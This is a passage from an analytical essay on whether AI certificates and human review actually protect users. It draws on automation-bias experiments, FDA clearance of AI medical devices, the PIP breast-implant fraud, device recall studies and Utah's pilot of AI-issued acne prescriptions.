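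This default can change once people have seen a certificate. In the third study by de Almeida and colleagues, each participant rated two systems. Some saw a label on the first and none on the second, while others saw no labels. People who had seen a label trusted the competence of the unlabelled second system less than those who had not (an average of 3.92 against 4.21), and they reported a lower intention to use it (3.03 against 3.32). This lower trust accounted for about a quarter of the trust gap between the labelled and unlabelled systems.

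De Almeida and colleagues probably made this effect stronger by stating that the second system had not received a certificate. In a shop, the badge would just be missing, and many buyers might not notice. Whether buyers should trust an unlabelled product less depends on why it has no label. In the worked example, a tool that failed the check has a 56% chance of a serious defect, compared with 20% for one that nobody checked. If small firms cannot afford an assessment, buyers who avoid their products will sometimes reject good tools, which is the opposite mistake to false confidence.

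*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) studies people's choices in a simulated market for lemons in which the products are AI systems. The experiment varied the share of poor systems and how much buyers learned about quality. Partial disclosure improved people's choices, but less so when poor systems were common. This is evidence against withholding information until assessors can disclose everything.

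The worked example suggests why the same information might help less in a bad market. If 60% of the tools are defective instead of 20%, the same check catches half of them, but the chance that a tool with a pass is defective rises from 12.2% to about 45%. A buyer who relies on experience from the better market would be far too confident in a pass. Even when a certificate gives an accurate catch rate, the buyer also needs to know roughly what share of such products is defective.

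### Certificates on systems that fail

*Certified But Imperfect*, an online study with 644 participants, examined how long the effect of a certificate lasts once people start to use a system, which ratings of imaginary products cannot show. Participants worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. Each participant's system was either certified or uncertified, and either reliable or unreliable. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI consulting, gives the main results in a summary with the same title.

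Before using the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 against 3.19 without a certificate) and reported lower vigilance (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability mattered most.

The lower vigilance is the best evidence in these experiments that a certificate can mislead. Some certified systems in the study were unreliable. If certificates were equally common on reliable and unreliable systems, as in most experiments of this type, they gave no information about a system's reliability, and any loss of vigilance left people worse off. The participants could not have known whether the certificates were informative, and most buyers of real products cannot know either.

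People seem to have corrected the mistake with experience, at least for a system whose errors they could notice. Users of many real products would get less feedback. A radiologist, for example, may never hear about a bleed that the scan reader missed. Rare failures are even harder to learn from, because a long run of successes may make the user more confident before one occurs.

People could also trust an adviser too much or too little because of one result that was partly luck, as Tausch and colleagues point out. At the end of the FinBot experiment, half of the participants read that their adviser had gained 10% a year and half that it had lost 3% a year, partly because of the state of the market. On a 7-point scale, the first group rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 and the second rated it at 3.42. The result had a large effect on people who had hardly reacted to a mathematical proof.

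A failure may also damage trust more when the system has a certificate. In *Certified But Imperfect*, people whose certified system performed badly were more disappointed than people with an equally bad uncertified one, and this disappointment lowered their trust. Tausch and colleagues expected a similar backlash against FinBot but found no clear sign of it, possibly because FinBot's certificate had not raised trust or because its caveats had prepared people for failure. Such a backlash gives a company that sells a poor product a reason not to advertise a certificate, but only if customers find out about the failures.

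According to OwnYourAI, certification helped people decide more appropriately when to rely on the AI, especially when the system was unreliable. This finding is based on how often people followed the AI's advice when it was correct. A certificate that made people follow all advice more often would improve this measure, but would also make them follow more bad advice.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 samples is infested or clean, and the AI is right about 60 of them. If the person accepts half of the AI's correct answers and half of its wrong ones, they get 50 samples right. If a certificate leads them to accept 70% of each, they follow 42 correct answers instead of 30 and get 54 samples right. But if the AI is right about only 40 samples, the same change increases the correct answers they follow from 20 to 28, while the number of samples they get right falls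 from 50 to 46. Following more correct advice is a real benefit, since people who ignore a good tool also make avoidable mistakes, but it isn't evidence that the certificate protected anyone from bad advice.

In interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay users, also summarised by OwnYourAI, the lay users viewed certification more positively than the experts did. The experts wanted certifiers of medical AI to assess how well the doctor and the AI perform together. This would count the errors doctors make by accepting wrong advice from the AI and by rejecting correct advice. If only some of the doctors knew about the certificate, the assessment would also show whether the certificate changed the result.

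The reported drop in vigilance was small, about 5%. If radiologists' ability to catch defective tools fell by the same proportion, from 60% to about 57%, then 5.3% of the tools sold in the worked example would do harm. That is slightly worse than the 4.9% with fully alert users, but much better than the 8% with no check. With a useless check, the same drop would raise the rate from 8% to 8.6%. On these figures, a moderately good check would easily make up for the lost vigilance. But participants rated their own vigilance before they had started work, and a small change in that rating could accompany a large change in how many errors they catch, or no change.

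## Do people check less when they trust a system?

In the certificate study, people reported how vigilant they were. Researchers who study automation bias usually count errors instead, and they distinguish two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a radiologist reports a bleed because the scan reader flagged a harmless shadow. In an error of omission, a person misses something the system failed to flag, as when a radiologist sends home a patient with a bleed that the scan reader missed.

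### The flight simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the monitor could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right.

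The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the monitor gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the instruction 3.92 times on average.

These students underestimated the monitor but still stopped looking. It announced 94% of events, and their average guess was about 81%. People can therefore become less vigilant without any false confidence, which complicates the argument that certificates do harm by making people too trusting.

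The monitor also helped. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, against 83.7 for the others. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, it would have left them worse off only if it had been wrong on more than about 20% of events. The monitor is therefore worth using if all events matter equally, but not if it misses a rare event that causes a death.

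### Why people stop looking

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) traces both kinds of error to attention. A person with several tasks cannot watch everything. If a machine has done one of the tasks well so far, the person keeps finding nothing wrong when checking it, and so gives more attention to the tasks still done by hand. They look at the raw information less often, or look at it without taking it in. Because failures are rare, this habit usually does no harm and becomes stronger.

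On this account, people's checking drops most when they are busy and the system's reliability has been steady. This happens to both experts and beginners, and practice alone does not prevent it.

Much of this behaviour is sensible, because an operator who constantly rechecked a nearly perfect system would do worse at their other tasks. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled checking a system's work until it proved good, then deciding, "I can offload this. Let it do it." Checking less becomes a problem when people cannot see the failures, as when a radiologist never hears about missed bleeds.

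### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects people. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them a suggested grade for each that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

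| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience mattered much more when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. Nobody graded mammograms without a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how much wrong suggestions hurt accuracy or how much right ones helped. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time would also be a poor one to buy, and radiologists might learn to distrust it.

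*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten NHS breast-screening readers performed with and without a commercial AI. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice, first without the AI and six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

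When the AI wrongly marked a healthy breast, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% without AI. If they had simply obeyed the tool, that share would have fallen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers suspected cancer without AI. The AI marked three places on it, none with a suspicion score above 35 out of 100, and only two readers then suspected cancer, perhaps because the low scores reassured the others.

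The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had not marked a cancer, the readers' eyes settled 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, a drop of about 6%, while the share of cancers they found fell by almost half. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, says readers missed the cancers because they looked less. But some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. If so, telling them to look harder would not help much.

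### Doctors with a faulty chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

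Physicians' diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the group given only error-free suggestions and 73.3% in the group given some flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points. These averages include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points. The course did not make physicians immune to flawed suggestions. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

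No group worked without ChatGPT either. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation that also measured how accurate 223 health professionals were without AI advice. Correct advice made them much more accurate, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate.

### Human review as a form of assurance

Organisations often respond to such risks by promising that a person will review the AI's output. This promise is a kind of assurance too, and human review is an immature technique unless somebody has measured how many errors the reviewers catch.

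Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that promising human oversight can do harm. Many policies let governments use an algorithm as long as a person has some control over the final decision. If people cannot do that job, the policy reduces the pressure to examine the algorithm, and its faults remain. This is similar to audit washing, except that the assurance comes from an overworked official's oversight instead of an audit report. Green would require agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

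There is limited evidence on whether people check a system less when they trust it. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks. One of the better recent tests is the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which an AI agent wrote code for 36 programmers. In two of each person's six tasks, the code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The programmers knew that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

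The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 usable cases and handed over faulty code in the other 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have revealed almost nothing. The time they took was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on fixing it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

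The programmers readily noticed the fault when the checks failed visibly, but this seems to have made them more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

Reviewers also can't correct errors they never see. Yorke applied the same rule to all eight setups for sorting parliamentary questions, sending a person any answer that scored below 0.99 on a measure of the model's confidence. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, partly because in some setups the program read the score before the model had reached its answer. Every setup had mislabelled roughly 360 of the 1,200 questions, but the one with the lowest share would have sent only about 11 for review, so even a perfect reviewer would have left nearly all its errors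 in place. Two government offices could truthfully announce the same review policy and get very different protection from it.

Even when reviewers see everything, their errors depend partly on the tool's. Suppose the scan-reading tool misses 6% of bleeds, and radiologists working without it would catch 71% of those. A hospital might calculate that both will miss only 1.7% of bleeds. But if the tool's failure to flag those bleeds lowers the radiologists' catch rate to 39%, as happened with the mammograms, both will miss 3.7%. The review is still useful, but more than twice as many bleeds are missed as the hospital expects.

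### Explanations that persuade

One popular remedy is to show users why the AI gave its answer, so they can spot bad reasoning. The explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that such explanations often don't accurately reflect what the AI computed, in which case the user is checking the wrong reasoning.

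People may also find an explanation convincing regardless of its content. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues, explanations with no real content led to about as much trust as real ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

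Explanations seem to work better when they make checking easy. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help, and found that people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation made errors much easier to see. If the scan reader outlines a suspected bleed, a radiologist can check that spot in seconds, which helps against errors of commission but not when the tool misses a bleed and so outlines nothing.

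Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing explanations with verification, in which qualified experts test an AI's predictions and certify its performance. This would give users better evidence, but they could also rely on the certificate instead of checking the AI's output themselves.

### What gets people to check

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, so it should be possible to reduce it. Holding people accountable appears to help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. In a related experiment that year, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone, and training about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

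Another approach is cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool to make people think before they accept its answer, for instance by giving their own first. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that this reduces over-reliance, but that people like it less than an easier interface. Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI's, and calls this the cheapest available protection. Vendors have a commercial reason to leave this step out, so hospitals may have to insist on it.

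Warnings about particular cases can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose suggestions were wrong in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each suggestion. The researchers calculated the score and traffic light from the ratings of three other language models. The group that saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the other group, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9.

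The trial doesn't show that these physicians checked more carefully, because they also had more information, and some may have followed the lights instead of ChatGPT. The traffic light is also an immature check, since it would be green for a wrong answer if the other three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

Whichever method an organisation chooses, it can plant errors and measure what share of them its reviewers catch. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an automated auditor in much the same way, and airport security services do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

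### People who do not simply obey

Some experts handle bad advice well. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians hard cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made the best choice in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following the recommendation. Physicians without advice made the best choice in 47.1%, though chance could explain the difference between the two groups.

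Many physicians started from a poor recommendation and moved to a similar but better treatment. One reported spending more time on the patient because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." But the recommendation still raised the share who chose exactly the AI's treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise was not significantly smaller when the advice was bad. Lists of options to consider or avoid, which leave physicians more freedom, did no better than the single recommendation. These physicians had to choose a treatment in every case, whereas a radiologist can move on from an unflagged scan, so the experiment is better evidence about following bad advice than about missing what a system fails to flag.

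People also tend to do better with AI help when results are averaged over many cases. *AI Consilium* cites 2026 reviews in which clinicians with a language model outperformed those without one on several diagnostic measures, though the studies they reviewed had a substantial risk of bias. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists were better at telling breasts with cancer from healthy ones when they had an approved AI system. As in the flight simulator, people can gain more from the many cases the system gets right than they lose on the few it gets wrong.

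*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, found that physicians with the chatbot's help wrote notes that were statistically indistinguishable from those of physicians without it. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot, but comparing notes cannot show whether they would have caught a serious error.

Economists have argued for longer about whether people take more risks when they are protected, which they call risk compensation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman argued that American drivers drove more dangerously because of compulsory seat belts and other protective equipment, and that this cancelled out the lives saved. Later studies mostly found small effects or none. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that seat-belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign of riskier driving.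 Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets, 18 of which did not support the idea.

These findings are good reason to doubt that people offset every gain in safety by taking less care. But the scan reader does some of the radiologist's looking, which makes it more like a driver-assistance system than a bicycle helmet. A certificate might be more like the helmet, since it examines no scans and changes only what the radiologist believes about the tool.

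### How much vigilance a certificate could remove

Experiments on automation bias usually vary a system's advice, reliability or presentation, and seldom whether it is certified. Dissanayake and colleagues came close, because every hidden defect in their experiment had passed a check with openly stated limits. But no participants saw the same code without the check, so we can't tell whether the pass made people inspect the code less. Researchers could test this directly by telling a random half of the radiologists using a scan-reading tool that it was certified, then counting the bleeds each half missed when the tool didn't flag them.

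The answer could change the result of the worked example, in which alert users catch 60% of defective tools. If a certificate lowered that rate by the same proportion as the AI's silence lowered sensitivity in the study by Taib and colleagues, users would catch about 33%. Then 8.2% of the tools sold would do harm, slightly more than the 8.0% with no check.

However, a tool that flags nothing can influence radiologists whether or not it has a certificate. If users of unchecked tools already catch only 33% of the defective ones, 13.4% of the tools sold do harm without a check. With the check, the figure is 8.2% if the certificate doesn't change how users behave, and 12.2% if they stop checking altogether. On these numbers, the weak check reduces harm however much the certificate lowers users' vigilance. Automation bias is therefore a weak argument for waiting where it is already strong, because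 users who check little can't check much less after certification.

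## Medical devices: what approval covered and what it was taken to mean

In most countries, the scan reader from the worked example would count as a medical device, and its developer would need some kind of official check before selling it. Regulators have run such checks for decades, and their records show what the checks missed and how easily doctors and patients can overestimate what passing one proves.

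### What the 510(k) route checks

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, sorts them into three classes by risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), AI devices most often fall in the middle class, and most reach the market through a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. A developer who takes this route has to:

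1. choose a "predicate", an older device that is already legally on sale
2. show that the new device has the same intended use
3. compare the technology, and show that any differences raise no new kind of question about safety
4. supply test results showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device as substantially equivalent to the predicate. For the scan reader, the tests could use stored scans with known bleeds. The developer usually doesn't have to try the tool on new patients.

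The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device. If reviewers accept a tool as equivalent when its accuracy is one percentage point lower, small losses can add up. After five generations, a tool that finds 94% of bleeds could be replaced by one that finds only 89%, although no tool was more than one point worse than its predicate.

The riskiest devices instead need full premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to produce clinical evidence about the device itself. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a full approval. It also agreed with a lower court that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". In 2008 the court shielded makers of fully approved devices from many lawsuits under state law, a protection that makers of devices cleared through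 510(k) generally lack.

People outside the courts often miss the distinction between clearance and approval. Under FDA rules, it is misleading for a company to suggest that clearance amounts to official approval. In July 2025, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's public list (96%) had been cleared through 510(k), according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Yet a research paper on these devices is titled *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, and a guide for general readers is called *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Patients can hardly be expected to know the difference when people who study these devices call them "approved". *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, more carefully describes clearance as certifying equivalence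 to a predicate, not clinical benefit.

### The PIP breast implants

Most medical devices go on sale in Europe without a government agency examining them first. A device needs a CE mark to be sold there. For the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer declares that it has met the rules. For any other device, the manufacturer gets the mark by hiring a notified body, usually a private firm that a national government has authorised to assess devices.

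The "lowest-risk" group could be wide. *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis* reports that manufacturers had self-certified 24 of 26 AI products for digital pathology under Europe's earlier rules for diagnostic tests. The only sign of this on the label was that the CE mark lacked the four-digit number that identifies a notified body. Newer rules put most such software in a higher class that needs outside review.

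Outside review can also fail. In 1997 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland as the notified body for its silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland is one of several German inspection companies that share the TÜV name, which also appeared on the certificate in the FinBot experiment.

TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for making and checking implants. In 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also approved PIP's design dossier, which described implants filled with medical-grade gel from an American supplier. But PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

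According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that time it never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that staff hid the evidence before the visits. TÜV Rheinland may have assessed the dossier correctly, but the implants that women received were not the ones it described.

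French surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medicines agency found the unapproved gel at the factory, and France took the implants off the market that month. By then, around 300,000 women in some 65 countries had them. In 2013, a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

Ten years earlier, in 2000, the FDA had inspected PIP's factory because the company wanted to sell saline implants in the United States. It sent PIP a warning letter listing at least 11 breaches of good manufacturing practice. Although the letter did not concern the silicone gel, it was a good reason to look harder at the company, but European sales continued.

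PIP implants did less medical harm than many women feared. In 2012 a British review led by Bruce Keogh found that they were two to six times as likely to rupture as other implants, but it found no significant long-term threat to health. Many women still had a second operation to remove their implants.

Courts disagreed about what duties the certifier owed these women. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV Rheinland would have learned from delivery notes and invoices that PIP was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may break the rules. It left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year, but in 2020 it accepted that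 a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. French courts first found TÜV Rheinland liable, then reversed that decision, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

The PIP case is strong evidence that a certificate can cover much less than people assume, but it is poor evidence that certificates make users careless. Patients could not have tested the gel with or without a CE mark, and surgeons evidently kept noticing ruptures. The certificate caused harm because it let the implants onto the market and gave the authorities little reason to visit the factory. Europe's later device regulation addresses this fairly directly by requiring notified bodies to visit unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

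### How many AI devices have clinical evidence

An AI developer can openly sell a medical device that nobody has tested on patients. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 FDA authorisations of AI devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%). Later studies covered more devices and defined evidence differently, so their headline figures vary widely. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng et al., 2026) counted any reported study of how a device performed in a clinical setting, while *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) looked for registered trials.

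| Study | Devices | Evidence counted | Devices that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 521 | Published clinical validation | About 57% |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | Reported clinical performance study | 505 (56%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Linked registered trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Trial with a patient outcome as its main measure | 3 (0.2%) |

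The low figures are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summary pages, so they would miss any trial that a summary did not mention. They counted patient outcomes, such as deaths, strokes or quality of life, only when these were a trial's main measure. Manufacturers may also have shown the FDA evidence that they never published.

The gap between 56% and 0.2% is still informative, because a study can show that a scan reader finds bleeds without showing that patients live longer. The tool might find mainly small bleeds that doctors would not treat, or flag so many harmless shadows that urgent scans wait longer. In radiology, the field with the most AI devices, Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 3 of 1,059 devices to a registered trial. A hospital that takes clearance to mean that a device helps patients is therefore assuming a benefit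 that very few developers have tried to show.

### Do devices with less evidence fail more often?

If clinical studies catch faults, devices that haven't been clinically studied should go wrong more often. Counting recalls is one way to check this. In the United States, recalls include corrections, such as software fixes, as well as removals from the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all 182 recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence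 interval 1.6 to 4.7).

The missing studies might have caught the faults, but other factors could also explain the recalls. Companies listed on the stock market made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch quickly. But listed companies also tend to sell more units, so more users can notice and report a fault, and the analysis did not adjust for sales.

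It also did not separate AI programs sold alone from AI built into equipment. Ren and colleagues did, and found that by August 2024 manufacturers had recalled 29 of 239 devices that combined software with equipment (12.1%), compared with 14 of 664 standalone programs (2.1%). A scanner can be recalled for a faulty cable, which no trial of its AI would have caught. If manufacturers of such equipment also report fewer clinical studies, the comparison will make missing studies look more dangerous than they are.

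Ren and colleagues found that, before any adjustment, recalls affected 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one, a threefold difference. After adjusting for the type of device and many other factors, they estimated that a typical device's one-year recall risk was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The first figure is only a third higher, and the uncertainty ranges (1.6% to 16.8% and 1.2% to 12.7%) largely overlap. For devices whose records did not show whether a study existed, the estimated recall rate was 1.39 times as high, but the uncertainty range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

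The adjusted figures could also understate the link, because Ren and colleagues adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after the devices went on sale. If poor testing lets through faults that lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they wanted to measure.

The two studies make it plausible that devices with clinical evidence are somewhat safer, but they don't establish by how much. Recalls also undercount faults, because errors that go unnoticed don't lead to recalls. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data in time, which would work even for faults that users can't see.

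### What the FDA did in 2026

IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, counted 1,614 entries in the FDA's list of AI devices after the 4 September 2026 update, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive.

In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from 510(k) review. RSNA, the radiologists' society, had objected that the exemption would let a company with one earlier clearance release entirely new products of the same kind without review. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025 alone, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, so the exemption could have affected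 many products.

The agency was right to worry about monitoring, because dropping the check before sale makes more sense when someone monitors the device afterwards. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, a paper on when to authorise AI systems, cites a review in which only 9.0% of FDA documents on AI devices contained a prospective study of the device after release.

The FDA has been more relaxed elsewhere. A manufacturer can now describe planned updates and how it will test them, then make those changes without a new submission. This spares developers a review for every small improvement, but a clearance can then cover versions that did not exist when the FDA granted it. The Congressional Research Service also describes the agency's recent guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors as somewhat deregulatory.

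Some of that advisory software falls outside the FDA's authority. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite it as a warning about weak clearance, but it was widely used without any FDA clearance, so it better illustrates the harm that can follow when nobody checks at all.

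According to The Medical Futurist, as of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess such devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

### What it costs to wait for better evidence

Europe's experience after PIP shows that stricter checks can create a backlog. The new device regulation, which applied from May 2021, required more clinical evidence and new certificates for devices already on sale. It also made notified bodies reapply for authorisation, and there were too few of them for the work. By October 2022, according to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates.

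The old certificates were to expire by May 2024. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, if manufacturers took steps towards new certificates. Many devices therefore stayed on sale for years longer based on the older, weaker checks. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation.

It is harder to say how many useful devices patients lost. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, about half of the companies planned to withdraw some products. But these were only plans, reported by companies that wanted looser rules, and some of the products may have had good substitutes or deserved to be withdrawn. The concern that patients would lose useful devices is more convincing for rare conditions, such as heart defects in newborns, because a manufacturer may earn too little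 from these devices to pay for new studies. In 2024 the EU issued guidance that lets such devices qualify with limited clinical data if the manufacturer keeps collecting more.

A rough calculation shows when it is worth waiting for a trial. Suppose a scan reader that works prevents ten missed bleeds a year at a hospital, and a defective one causes twenty extra. In the worked example, 12.2% of the tools that pass the check are defective, so a hospital that buys one now prevents about 6.3 missed bleeds a year on average. Suppose also that a two-year trial would identify every defective tool. A hospital that waits for the trial prevents none in the first two years and ten a year after that, so it needs about five and a half years from now to catch up with one that buys immediately.

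Few AI products stay the same for that long, and a hospital that monitors its tool and returns a bad one would gain even more from buying early. But whether to buy early depends heavily on how harmful the defects are. If a defective tool caused 100 extra missed bleeds a year instead of 20, buying early would do more harm than good on average, and the hospital should wait for the trial.

### Utah's acne pilot

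In October 2026 Utah began a test of AI with more independence than any of these devices. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the one-year pilot allows Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) mentions two other pilots that Utah added around the same time, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

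*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

The word "approves" in that headline overstates what the state did. Utah's AI office can agree to suspend certain rules for a company for a limited time, and the Utah Department of Commerce says such an agreement is not an endorsement or approval of the technology. A patient who reads that the state "approved" an AI prescriber may well assume that state officials found it safe, but the pilot is partly meant to test whether it is.

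By the 3/*n* rule, 100 reviewed prescriptions without a serious error would rule out an error rate above about 3%, and 500 would rule out a rate above about 0.6%. At a rate just under 0.6%, about 60 of the next 10,000 patients would get a seriously wrong prescription. The table gives the chance of at least one error among the reviewed patients.

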